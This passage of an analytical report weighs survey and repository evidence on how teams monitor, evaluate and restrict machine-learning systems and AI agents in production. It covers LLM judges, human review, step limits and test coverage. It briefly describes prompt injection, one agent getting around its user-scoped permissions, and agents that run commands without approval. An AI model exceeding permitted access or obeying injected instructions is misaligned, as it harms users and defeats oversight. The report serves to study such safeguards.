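The total therefore depends on what counts as monitoring. The 77% includes teams that wait for users to complain. Without them the figure is 68%, and if monitoring has to include some automation, it is 49%. These differences matter for safety evidence because an automated check can leave an entry every time it runs, even when it finds nothing. Someone who glances at a dashboard usually leaves no record, and user feedback covers only the faults that users report. Practitioners have no common standard here, and nine of the sources in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues describe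 this as a problem.

The participants also described what they monitor. Most of the checks compared a number, such as a model's accuracy or response time, with a threshold. They monitored fairness, privacy and cost far less often. Yet when the researchers asked what people consider important to monitor, safety received 9% of selections and fairness 8%, not far behind model performance at 12% and response time at 11%. Selecting fairness on a questionnaire takes little effort, while monitoring it requires extra tools and data on the groups concerned, so the answers about current practice are probably the better guide to what a company's records contain.

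### Counting people and counting models

Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024) report earlier and less encouraging results in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*. They ran their survey from January to April 2022, sending it to partner companies and posting it on social media. Of the 276 people who responded, 188 completed every section. They came from 25 countries, mostly in Europe and South America, and Brazil had the most participants. Data scientists were the largest group, and 45% of the participants worked for companies with at least 2,000 employees.

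The researchers asked what percentage of the projects that reach production have models "actually being monitored", going by the respondent's own experience. The 160 people who answered gave very different estimates:

| Estimated share of deployed projects with monitored models | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than 20% | 33% |
| 20% to 40% | 21% |
| 40% to 60% | 19% |
| 60% to 80% | 8% |
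| 80% to 100% | 19% |

The 33% is the share of people who gave a low estimate, not the share of models that have or lack monitoring. If each estimate lay at the middle of its band, the average would be about 42%.

A small example shows how this fits with the 77%. Suppose ten engineers have each deployed ten models, each from a separate project. Eight of them monitor only their three most important models, and two monitor nothing. If a researcher asks the engineers whether they monitor their production systems, 80% will say yes. If the researcher asks about each project instead, only 24 of the 100 will turn out to be monitored.

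The 2022 answers can be roughly converted to the yes-or-no form. Two thirds of the respondents said that at least 20% of projects were monitored, so they must all have known of some monitored projects, as must anyone in the lowest band who gave a figure above zero. If they had simply been asked whether they had ever seen a deployed model monitored, at least 67% would therefore have said yes, which is close to the 77% published in 2025. Because the two surveys also differ in countries, job titles and wording, they provide no good evidence that monitoring has become more common.

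Zimelewicz and colleagues also found that 71% of 168 respondents said they did not follow MLOps principles. Their question was about MLOps practices and principles in general, with an automated pipeline for retraining and deploying models as an example. A team that monitored its model closely but retrained it by hand could reasonably have answered no, so the 71% is not a reliable estimate of the share of teams without monitoring.

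Nearly three quarters of the respondents considered deployment and monitoring highly relevant. About half found deployment difficult, but only about 30% found monitoring difficult, which is surprising given how many described projects without monitoring. They may have underestimated a job they had rarely done, or ready-made platforms may have made monitoring easier. The problems they described fit the first explanation better. Among the 116 people who named problems, the most common were having to build their own monitoring tools and not knowing which metrics to choose. Some said they had no experience of monitoring models.

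### How exact the percentages are

Zimelewicz and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each percentage, which is meant to show how far the result could be from the true value because they questioned only a sample of people. For the 33%, the interval is 32.8% to 33.3%. That cannot be right for practitioners in general, because one person is 0.6% of a group of 160, so a single changed answer would move the result by more than the width of the interval.

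The usual calculation starts from the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's percentage and the true one. For a share *p* of *n* people, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.33 and *n* = 160, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or 7.3 points here, so it runs from about 26% to 40%. This is about 30 times as wide as the printed interval.

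The researchers used bootstrapping, which normally gives almost the same answer as this formula. A computer draws 160 answers at random from the 160 it has, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculates the percentage. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. The printed interval instead seems to describe the average of the 1,000 results, which varies less than a single result by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. Dividing 7.3 points by 32 gives 0.23, almost exactly half the width of the printed interval. An interval for that average shrinks as the computer draws more samples, even if the researchers survey no one else.

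The percentages don't change, but their margins of error should be wider. The range is about 64% to 78% for the 71% who did not follow MLOps principles. The same formula gives about 68% to 86% for the 77% in the later survey who monitor.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula is meant for a random sample of all practitioners. Nobody has a list of all practitioners, so researchers use convenience samples of people who are easy to reach. People who care about monitoring are probably more willing to spend 20 minutes answering questions about it, which would make monitoring look more common than it is. Zimelewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not random, but argue that their participants had backgrounds similar to those of Microsoft's machine learning teams. People with similar backgrounds may still have different habits.

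Newer surveys still recruit in the same ways. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) recruited through the researchers' contacts in more than 50 organisations in the European Union, who were encouraged to forward the questionnaire. Very large organisations were overrepresented among the 185 people who finished it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents for software work, recruited 55 of its 80 valid respondents through Prolific. The researchers had discarded nine of the 89 submissions because the answers did not show that the person had built such an agent. Surveys with no way to check participants' experience may include such people.

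More responses would not remove this kind of bias. Naveed and colleagues count 720 participants across the seven practitioner surveys in their review. Pooling their answers would give a narrow interval, but one centred on the wrong value if most of the surveys attracted the same sort of volunteer. Adding up such studies can also count people twice. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), for example, reports on the same 188 people as Zimelewicz and colleagues.

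### Do people who monitor have more problems?

In *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, 70% of the participants said they had run into problems with machine learning systems in production. The problems they described most often were poor or declining model outputs, followed by slow responses and overloaded infrastructure. The researchers also compared these answers with whether people monitored their systems:

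| | Had met problems | Had met none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor their systems | 58% | 19% | 77% |
| Do not monitor | 10% | 11% | 21% |

About 75% of those who monitor had met problems (58 of every 77), compared with about 48% of those who do not (10 of every 21). A manager who judged teams only by the number of reported problems would prefer the teams without monitoring.

One reading is that people who monitor notice problems that others miss. Suppose 75% of each group had a problem. The four cells cover about 19 people who do not monitor, so about 14 of them would have had a problem, but only 9 reported one. The other 5 would have had a problem without knowing it.

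The opposite reading is that problems lead teams to start monitoring. Suppose 100 teams begin without monitoring, and 70 of them have a failure that nobody could miss, such as a crash during a holiday sale. If 58 of those 70 then install monitoring, along with 19 of the 30 that had no trouble, the result is almost exactly the same table, even though no team overlooked a failure.

To tell these readings apart, researchers would need to know whether the problem or the monitoring came first, which the survey did not cover. It would also help to know which kinds of problem people with and without monitoring reported, but the researchers published these only for all participants combined. If monitoring mainly reveals problems, people who monitor should report many more quiet failures, such as drift, but about as many crashes and slow responses as everyone else. If problems prompt monitoring, people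 who monitor should report more crashes too.

Experience alone could also produce the pattern, because someone who has worked on many large systems has had more chances to meet a problem and to work with monitoring. The interviews contain examples of both readings. Engineers turned past failures into new tests, and one team took months to notice a faulty filter. Both effects are probably real, but the table doesn't show how large either is.

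It also rests on very few people. About 70 participants monitor their systems and 21 do not. The percentages in the four cells add up to 98, so about two people are missing, probably from the cell for those who had problems and do not monitor. The cells for people with problems add up to 68%, but the researchers report 70%. The cells for people who do not monitor add up to 21%, but the researchers report 23%. Changing the figure for people who had problems and do not monitor from 10% to 12% would close both gaps. The rate of problems among participants who do not monitor would then be 11 of 21, or 52%, instead of 9 of 19.

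Including those two people reduces the difference between the groups from 28 points (95% interval about 4 to 53) to 23 points (about 0 to 47). The evidence therefore leans towards more reported problems among people who monitor, but it is compatible with anything from no difference to a very large one.

For a safety assessor, the hardest answers to interpret are those from the ten or so people who don't monitor their models and report no problems. Some of them may run simple, stable systems that need little attention. The others could have had models that were wrong for months without noticing, and they would still report no problems.

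### Repair times and difficulties

The participants also estimated how long they take to identify and fix a problem. The most common answer was one to two days, given by 44%. Another 16% said less than a day, and 39% said three days or more, including 12% who said more than a week.

These figures cover only the problems that somebody found, and they do not separate the time a fault goes unnoticed from the time it takes to repair. If a model begins to decline in January, an engineer notices in June and a retrained version is ready the next day, the engineer could honestly answer "one day" or "five months", depending on whether they count from the discovery or from the start of the decline. Where true labels take weeks or months to arrive, as in card fraud, a team cannot find a fault within two days if only those labels would reveal it. An assessor who wants to know how long users were exposed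 to a fault needs three dates for each incident: when it began, when someone noticed it and when the repair took effect.

The researchers then asked an open question about the difficulties of monitoring, and only 34% of the participants answered it, or about 31 people. Their answers fell into four themes:

- **Extra work and cost (40%)**, which included learning new tools, dealing with false alarms and paying for storage and labels.
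- **Setting up the monitors (31%)**, especially choosing metrics and alert thresholds.
- **Connecting monitoring tools to the existing system (21%)**.
- **Poor or missing data (8%)**, including missing ground truth.

The complaints about false alarms and thresholds match what engineers said in interviews, but the low rank of missing ground-truth labels doesn't fit with one engineer's statement to Shankar and colleagues that late feedback was the biggest problem in monitoring. Only two or three answers (8%) mentioned missing labels, which is too few to support a ranking, though the survey's researchers conclude that missing labels were not a major concern. Some respondents may also not have mentioned labels because they monitor things that don't require any, such as response times.

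The question went only to people who monitor, so those who had tried to set up monitoring and given up were not asked why, though they may have faced the most serious obstacle. Zimelewicz and colleagues asked all their respondents about problems, which may be why inexperience appears in those answers but is not one of the four themes here.

### Which practices teams adopt

Surveys can also ask about specific practices without using the word "monitoring". For *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020), Serban, van der Blom and colleagues collected 29 practices from research papers, company guides and blogs, and asked practitioners how far their teams followed each one, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". They kept 313 usable responses. The results predate language-model products, so they are now mainly of historical interest,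 but they show which practices teams adopted first.

The most widely adopted practices concerned training. Teams chose a measurable objective, shared it among their members and kept track of versions of their data, models and code. Practices for checking a live system, and tests of the code itself, came lower:

| Practice | Rank among 29 |
|---|---|
| Continuously monitor deployed models | 12 |
| Roll back automatically to an earlier model | 13 |
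| Check for skew between models | 17 |
| Log predictions with the model's version and inputs | 19 |
| Test all code that computes features | 23 |
| Run new models in shadow mode | 25 |
| Run automated regression tests | 27 |

Regression tests check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Tests and skew checks rank low, which is similar to what Breck and colleagues found at Google three years earlier.

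A practice's rank does not show how many teams follow it. Serban and colleagues illustrate their method with checks on data from outside sources, which ranked 22nd. About 10% of respondents had adopted these checks completely, 34% at least mostly and 66% at least partially, so the practice could be called rare or common depending on the threshold. A yes-or-no question about monitoring hides the same range, because a respondent with one half-finished dashboard has to decide whether to answer yes.

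The sample probably favoured teams that already believed in these practices. Serban and colleagues sent the questionnaire to their own contacts and to people who had written the publications recommending the practices, and asked them to pass it on. Research labs lowered the figures for deployment, since many of them build prototypes that never go live. Technology companies and larger teams reported higher adoption.

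The researchers also asked about benefits, such as whether a team could trace a live model's output back to the model's settings and input data. In their statistical models, logging predictions was especially important for this, although it was only the 19th most adopted practice. This is plausible, because an engineer cannot reproduce a disputed prediction without knowing its inputs and which version of the model made it. But the same person rated both the practice and the benefit, and someone who thinks well of the team may rate both highly. Serban and colleagues say that they measured perceived effects and have not established that these match the real effects.

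*AlphaEval* (2026), which introduces a test of AI agents based on work from real companies, reports more recent figures. Between December 2025 and January 2026, its researchers invited 50 AI product companies linked to a start-up accelerator to answer a survey about their needs, and 27 did. Seven of the 27 had no explicit criteria for evaluating their products, and nine relied entirely on a small set of model examples that people checked by hand. Three had a structured test dataset with automated evaluation, and six used A/B tests to feed results back into development. Developers did the testing as a side task in 19 companies, and three companies depended entirely on user feedback after release.

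These companies were young, and the researchers had an interest in showing that better evaluation was needed, since they were offering a method for it. But they report how many companies they invited, so readers can calculate how much the missing answers could change a result. Of the 27 companies that replied, 19 had little or no confidence that a new version of their product was better than the old one. Among all 50 invited, the share with little or no confidence could range from 38%, if all 23 companies that did not reply were confident, to 84%, if none were.

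## Studies of teams that run AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, a database or a code editor, to carry out a task in several steps. Agents are harder to test than a fraud detector because their tasks often have no single correct answer and an early mistake can spoil every later step. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked teams whose agents were in real use how they knew the agents worked. Most teams had people check the outputs, and few had a set of test tasks with known answers. The teams controlled risk mainly by restricting what the agents could do.

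### Twenty cases and 86 survey responses

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025. They interviewed the engineers behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and 6 in final pilots. The agents' tasks included processing insurance claims, diagnosing faults in cloud services and moving code to a newer version of its software. The researchers started with contacts at large technology companies and then widened the search, but 15 of the 20 cases still came from late-stage or mature organisations.

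They also ran a 47-question online survey, which they advertised at a Berkeley summit, at an industry meetup, in an online course and on social media. It drew 306 valid responses. Only 111 respondents said what stage their system had reached, and the main analysis covers the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot.

The researchers did the interviews first and designed the survey partly to confirm what they had heard. In both, people did much of the checking and agents had little freedom, but the results differed on other points. 61% of the survey respondents who answered the question had built their agent with a ready-made framework, compared with 3 of the 20 interviewed teams. About half of the agents in the survey mainly served the company's own employees, compared with 5 of the 20 interview cases.

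The two groups were clearly different, which makes their agreement on human checking more convincing. But comparing them cannot reveal errors they share. The data for both groups come from developers' own accounts, and the researchers drew on their professional networks to find participants. The data also cover only agents that reached users, so they leave out any team that gave up on its agent because nobody could check its work.

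### What the 74% is based on

Pan and colleagues report that 74% of deployed agents rely on human checking and 52% on an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. Only 31 of the 86 people in the survey answered the question about evaluation, which was in an optional second part, so the percentages represent 23 and 16 people. The usual formula gives 95% intervals of about 59% to 89% for human checking and about 34% to 69% for the LLM judge.

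Twelve of the 31 used both human checks and a model, so 11 used only human checks, 4 used only a model, and 4 used neither. If the two methods were equally common among all teams, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur by chance about one time in eight. Human checking is probably more common, but this survey can't establish that.

The categories are also broad. Human checking includes expert review, checking citations by hand, ratings from a crowd, and red teaming, in which people try to provoke failures. The questionnaire groups LLM judges with five other model-based methods, such as generating several answers and comparing them, so fewer than 52% of teams may use an LLM judge. Respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in their system but did not say which mattered most, although the paper's abstract says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". They could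 tick human checking whether their team read ten outputs a month or all of them.

Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark set, meaning a fixed collection of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live system. Four of the other five assembled their benchmark sets from existing material such as logs and support tickets, and the fifth built one from scratch with expert labels. Teams in regulated fields found no public data to use, and some spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that adapts its agent to every client would need a new set for each one.

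Without such a set, a team that rewrites its instructions to the model can't rerun earlier tasks to see what got worse. Coding agents are a partial exception, because a team can quickly check whether a program compiles and passes its tests. The insurance team had no such quick check and learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

### A judge, an expert and a random sample

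Two of the interviewed teams, one with the insurance agent and one with an assistant for cloud engineers, described how they combine a judge with human experts:

1. The agent produces an output.
2. The judge gives it a confidence score.
3. An expert reviews every output with a low score.
4. The team also draws a random sample of the high-scoring outputs for an expert to review.

Suppose the agent produces 1,000 outputs a day and 50 of them are wrong. The judge gives 100 outputs a low score, including 30 of the wrong ones, and the experts catch all 30. The other 20 errors are among the 900 outputs with high scores. If experts review a random 5% of these, or 45 outputs, they will find about one error a day, and about 19 will get through.

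The random sample of high-scoring outputs catches few errors, but it is the most valuable part of the procedure as evidence because it lets the team estimate how often those outputs are wrong. The low-scoring outputs can't be used for this, because they include only outputs the judge has already flagged. After 30 days the experts will have read 1,350 high-scoring outputs and found about 30 errors, so the team can estimate that roughly 2% of the outputs it trusts are wrong.

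Some errors are still likely to escape. A severe mistake that happens once a day and always receives a high score will enter the sample only about once every 20 days. An expert may approve it if it looks reasonable, particularly when the correct answer depends on something that hasn't happened yet, such as an insurer's decision. The judge may also make the same errors as the agent, since both are language models trained on similar text. And if the judge receives only the final answer, it can't flag the agent's earlier actions, such as opening a file the task didn't require.

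Every interviewed team that used a model to judge outputs also had people review them. In the survey, however, 4 of the 16 respondents with model-based checks reported no human checks.

### Testing the judge

A team can test its judge by having people label the same outputs and comparing the results. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models respect research integrity norms, is a favourable example. Three people labelled about 1,000 model responses. GPT-5.5 agreed with their majority verdict in 91% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 92% of the cases where it returned a valid judgment. Agreement was lowest for prompts with a hidden purpose, though the people also agreed with each other least on those.

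A poor judge can agree with people most of the time if most outputs are good, just as a poor fraud detector can have high accuracy if most transactions are legitimate. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested models as checkers of BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other not. About 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so a checker that approved every pair would have agreed with the human majority 94.5% of the time. The models agreed with the majority 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but they found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs.

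A single person found 47% of the faulty pairs, more than a panel of models did, because the person objected far more often. But only 16% of the person's objections were right, compared with 29% of the panel's. Which is better depends on how serious misses and false alarms are, and a team that reports only overall agreement can't weigh the two. *SciIntBench* avoids this problem by also reporting Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A judge that approves everything has a kappa of 0, and a perfect score is 1. The two models in *SciIntBench* scored about 0.86 and 0.87.

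Even researchers often skip this comparison or do it on a small scale. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies that used LLM judges in medicine. Thirteen used no human experts to validate the judge, and another 21 used between one and four. One would expect more care in published medical research than in an ordinary product team.

### Scores that nobody acts on

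Between February and May 2025, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Only three used LLM judges, for instance to check whether a chatbot's answers were based on the documents it had retrieved. Another participant had rejected them as a "black box". Seventeen collected user feedback, 15 worked with experts, and 12 began with "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and forms an impression. Neither this study nor the one by Pan and colleagues reports how many teams had compared their judge's verdicts with people's.

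Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a reasonable response to systems whose outputs vary and have no agreed right answer. One participant described watching users of a voice system think aloud. The engineers took an odd response for a bug, but the user was delighted with it. An automatic score would not have settled who was right. Another participant, who built a creative-writing assistant, ran the same prompts for every character and recorded a mark out of ten for each answer in a spreadsheet. The marks were subjective, but recording them made it possible to compare versions. An outside assessor can't use impressions that nobody wrote down.

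Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning results into improvements. A low score might come from the prompt, the model, the search system or some combination, and the score doesn't show which. One participant had asked what the team would do if its chatbot scored 0.5 on how well its answers were based on its sources. The best reply was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad enough score would lead them to withdraw the product. Another participant described colleagues who heard about a problem late in development and released the product anyway.

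A monthly chart of scores provides no protection if no score would have changed what the team did, even though it looks like oversight. An assessor who reads such records as safety evidence could ask for the threshold at which the team has agreed to act, and for an occasion when it did.

Larger companies have similar trouble. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36% of teams had proper mechanisms for evaluating their language-model products.

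### Restricting the agent

In the study by Pan and colleagues, developers put agents into production even though few could say how reliable the agents were. The developers limited the damage a mistake could do.

Of the 60 survey respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and 47% said at most four. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the order of the work in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and identifies risks, in that order. It can decide how to do each part but can't change the plan.

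Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in a live service and writes a bug report with a proposed repair. An engineer reviews the proposal and makes the repair. Three teams confined their agents to a sandbox and merged their changes only after software checks. Interviewed teams also described releasing agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there have less serious consequences and an expert is close by.

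There is a good case that this is sound engineering. A read-only agent can't delete a customer database, so a team can rule out that failure without measuring the agent's error rate. Measuring rare failures is also very slow. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a team whose experts check 50 outputs a day will see fewer than two a year on average.

But a restriction prevents only the harm it was designed for. Read-only access doesn't stop an agent from showing confidential information to the wrong person, and 69% of the 29 respondents who answered a question about data said that their agents retrieve confidential or sensitive information. One team tried to give its agent the same permissions as the user it was serving, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting settings.

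When an engineer approves each action, safety depends on how carefully that engineer reviews it. Pan and colleagues did not measure how often reviewers catch a bad proposal. An engineer who has approved 200 good repairs in a row has good reason to skim the next one, much as on-call engineers learn to skim alerts.

The lack of measurement becomes a bigger problem when a team wants to loosen the restrictions. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the task. An agent that takes ten steps will succeed about 90% of the time, but one that takes a hundred will succeed only 37% of the time. If the chance of an error is 0.1% per step, the hundred-step agent will succeed about 90% of the time. (Real agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the true figures would be somewhat better.) A team that has never measured its error rate doesn't know which of these rates its agent is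 closer to, and it can't learn much about that from a good record on ten-step tasks.

Restrictions enforced by software are therefore good evidence that the particular harms they block won't occur, and probably better evidence than any error rate these teams could have measured. Human approval is weaker evidence unless the team tests the reviewers too, for instance by secretly including proposals it knows are wrong.

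Pan and colleagues also found that agents still in development were allowed more steps than those in use, and they think teams tighten the limits as an agent approaches release. It could also be that agents with tight limits are more likely to be released.

### What has changed since late 2025

The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Much more capable models have since replaced them, and there is little research on how companies run the newer agents. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a review of 355 papers, found plenty of work on testing but few studies that observed real development or ongoing operation. Most of the recent evidence comes from journalists, analysts and the companies themselves.

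*Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) suggests that agents now do longer pieces of work while people keep the final decision. It describes a bank, DBS, that uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, while employees are responsible for the final analysis. A limit of ten steps would rule out a chain that long. At the utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electrical grid, and engineers review the results. Lorica warns that most published results of this kind come from vendors or from the companies that use the agents.

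Replacing a model also weakens the evidence a team has collected, because good results with the old model are, strictly speaking, a record of a different system. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that a newer model could break an agent that had worked well, and one kept old models running beside the new for this reason. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat in which 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year. Of these, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 13% said it took almost none.

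VentureBeat has also asked whether companies let automated checks replace human approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August, 56% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents already allowed certain production changes based on automated evaluation alone or were building towards this within a year. The same figure for July was 75%.

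The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies with such agents. In July and August, VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part, so neither sample was random. If both had been random and July's group was about the same size, the 95% interval for the fall would be roughly 7 to 31 points, and chance alone would not explain the fall.

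One known difference between the groups is that people with the final say on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. They were more willing than others to do without human review, so having more of them should have raised the August figure slightly. Reweighting the August answers to July's mix gives about 55%, so the change in mix does not explain the fall. Among these buyers alone, the share fell from 88% to 61%.

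Other differences between the companies, such as their size or line of business, could still be responsible. In the same two surveys, the use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in a month. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so the simplest explanation is that VentureBeat reached a different set of companies. Caution may also have contributed, especially since the 75% and 56% include plans, which managers can quickly drop. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) describes an earlier wave of 157 companies, in which the share was about two thirds, apparently counting companies that had no agents. Three results that vary this much are poor evidence of a trend in either direction.

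Responses about the tests themselves changed less between waves. In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test before release said that at least one agent or language-model feature had passed those tests and then failed customers within the past year, up from half in the earlier wave. The figure is not a failure rate for agents, because a company with many agents has more chances to see such a failure.

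## What is tested in public code

Interviews and surveys depend on what engineers say about their tests, but open-source projects publish the tests themselves. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source AI agents and found ordinary software tests in 87% of them. Only 5% had tests for whether a hostile web page or file could lead the agent to act against its user's wishes. Similarly, researchers who have read individual tests report that most check the code around a model and few check what the model does.

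### How researchers study tests

A repository is an online folder that holds a project's code and the history of its changes. Researchers who study the tests in repositories usually work in these steps:

1. **Select projects.** They search the hosting site GitHub and drop projects that look unpopular, inactive or experimental. The usual measure of popularity is the number of stars, which users give to projects they like.
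2. **Find the tests.** They look for files or folders with "test" in the name.
3. **Classify the tests.** They read a sample and note what each test checks, or write a program that sorts tests by the names in the code.
4. **Run the tests.** A few researchers also measure how much of the code the tests reach.

A unit test runs a small piece of code, such as a single function, on a chosen input and checks the result. Most unit tests also serve as regression tests, because teams rerun them after each change. Coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests, measured either in lines (line coverage) or in the possible outcomes of each decision, such as both sides of an "if" (branch coverage).

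High coverage is compatible with never testing the model. Suppose a shop's support chatbot contains this function:

```python
def reply(question):
    answer = model(PROMPT + question)
    if "ESCALATE" in answer:
        return send_to_staff(question)
    return answer
```

Calling the real model in every test would be slow and expensive, and its answers would vary, so the developer replaces it with a mock, a stand-in that returns fixed text. In one test the mock returns "ESCALATE", and the developer checks that the question goes to staff. In the other it returns "You have 30 days to return shoes", and the developer checks that the customer receives this sentence. The two tests run every line and both branches, so coverage is 100%.

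Neither test runs the model, so both would still pass if it told customers that they have 90 days, or if somebody deleted the returns policy from the prompt. To test the model's behaviour, the developer would have to send the real model, say, 200 questions with known answers and require at least 190 correct replies. That test would not raise the coverage figure, because the other two already run every line.

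The tests with the mock are still worth having. If a programmer accidentally changes "in" to "not in", the chatbot will send routine questions to staff and show customers the word "ESCALATE", and both tests will fail.

### Tests in 157 agents

Dai and colleagues searched GitHub for phrases such as "AI agent" and "coding agent" and found 5,852 results before removing duplicates and unsuitable projects. They kept projects that had at least 100 stars in May 2026, that anyone could run, and that let a language model act, for instance by running commands or editing files. Software engineering agents were the largest group, with 42 projects, followed by personal assistants with 31 and coding assistants with 30.

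The reviewers sorted the tests into four overlapping categories:

| Category | Example of what a test checks | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | Does OpenHands, a coding agent, clean up old sandboxes? | 137 (87%) |
| Security and safety tests | Does Browser Use, which operates a web browser, block forbidden sites? | 95 (61%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks and red-team tests | Does the model in Google's Gemini CLI choose the expected tools in the expected order? | 78 (50%) |
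| Prompt-injection and other adversarial tests | Does oh-my-claudecode, an add-on for a coding agent, reject suspicious file paths? | 8 (5%) |

Prompt injection is an attack in which a web page, file or message contains instructions for the model that the user never gave. It matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent may carry out the instructions.

Dai and colleagues also report that 97.8% of the affected projects had no tests for prompt injection. That matches 44 of the 45 projects in which the reviewers recorded a path from untrusted material to an agent's actions. If the percentage is based on those 45, the reviewers recorded no such path in seven of the eight projects that test for prompt injection. Their record of these paths is therefore probably incomplete, since developers who test for the attack presumably believe that their agent is exposed to it.

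Even the 5% may overstate how often developers test the model's response to an attack. The oh-my-claudecode tests check that the code rejects file paths that contain line breaks or lead out of the permitted folder, and that a fixed header comes before any other text in the prompt. These are sensible tests of the code, but they can't show whether the model would obey an instruction hidden in a file with an ordinary name.

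A restriction enforced by software is good evidence against a harm only if it covers every route to that harm. In 148 of the 157 projects, the model could affect the host computer through commands. Of these, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation and 103 had a sandbox. But 152 of the 157 projects offered several routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might not cover another. For example, an agent might ask before running a command in its chat window but run the same command without asking in automatic mode. In one security tool, hexstrike-ai, the reviewers found that a request could reach the computer's command line without a login, and they found no sandbox.

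Dai and colleagues recommend giving each powerful route a test that fails when somebody removes its safeguard. An assessor could check an existing project the same way by switching off the approval step and running all the tests. If they still pass, a routine update could remove that safeguard without any test failing.

The reviewers recorded whether a test or safeguard existed but did not check that it worked. They found candidates using automated searches and language-model summaries, then checked them by hand. They did not measure how often two reviewers agreed on a category while developing the scheme, so the boundary between categories such as conventional tests and safety tests is uncertain. This uncertainty could change the 61% or the 50% by some percentage points, but it can hardly explain the difference between 137 projects and 8.

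### The model and its prompt

For *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 15,964 tests from 39 frameworks, which are reusable software for building agents, and 110,891 tests from 439 applications that use such frameworks. They then drew random samples of 377 and 382 tests and recorded which part of the agent each one checked.

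Tools, databases, data converters and similar resources were the subject of 112 framework tests (30%) and 149 application tests (39%). The language model was the subject of 18 framework tests and 19 application tests, about 5% of each sample. Roughly four tests in each sample, about 1%, covered prompts. In older machine learning projects, the model received 24% to 30% of the testing effort.

Hasan and colleagues illustrate the risk with an invented smart-home agent. When its user says it is too dark to read, the agent turns on the lights. After the company that supplies the model updates it without notice, the agent responds to the same remark by asking whether the user would like a lamp on. That is a reasonable reply, but it leaves the lights off. The developer's tests compare the output of fixed code with fixed text, so none of them fails. A regression test for the prompt would send the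 same sentence to each new version of the model and check whether the model still calls the tool that controls the lights.

Developers have practical reasons to avoid such tests. A test that sometimes fails for no reason soon loses its value as a warning, and checking free text often requires an LLM judge. Hasan and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a GPT-5 reasoning model used as the judge cost nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations. At that price, scoring 200 answers after each of 20 changes a day would cost about $316 a day. Only 1.1% of the application tests, and none of the framework tests, used DeepEval, a tool that scores outputs with an LLM judge. Fewer than 1% in either group reduced the model's randomness to make results repeatable.

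The 1% for prompts is a share of tests, which is a poor measure of how well developers have tested their prompts. An agent may have one main prompt and 500 helper functions, so even a careful team would write far more tests for the functions. A single test can also send hundreds of questions to the model. Hasan and colleagues counted only Python functions and files whose names begin with "test_", so they would have missed an evaluation script in a folder called "evals". These limitations help explain how half of the projects Dai and colleagues reviewed could have evaluations or similar checks when so few individual tests concern the model.

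A few large projects also dominate the results. Ten applications contained about 70% of all application tests, and Hasan and colleagues sampled each project in proportion to its number of tests. About 270 of the 382 sampled application tests must therefore come from those ten, so the percentages describe the typical test better than the typical project.

### When the tests run but miss the fault

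File names don't show whether a test would detect a fault. For *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the tests of ten well-known agents, each with at least 10,000 stars and a working test suite. The researchers concentrated on the harness, the software that connects the model to tools, memory and safeguards. They singled out harness code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads the model's reply and decides which tool to call.

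On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in this model-dependent code and 41% of its branches. The researchers then used mutation testing, in which a program inserts small faults, such as swapping "greater than" for "less than", and reruns the tests. The mutation score, which is the share of these faults that make at least one test fail, averaged 34% and ranged from 4% to 71% across agents.

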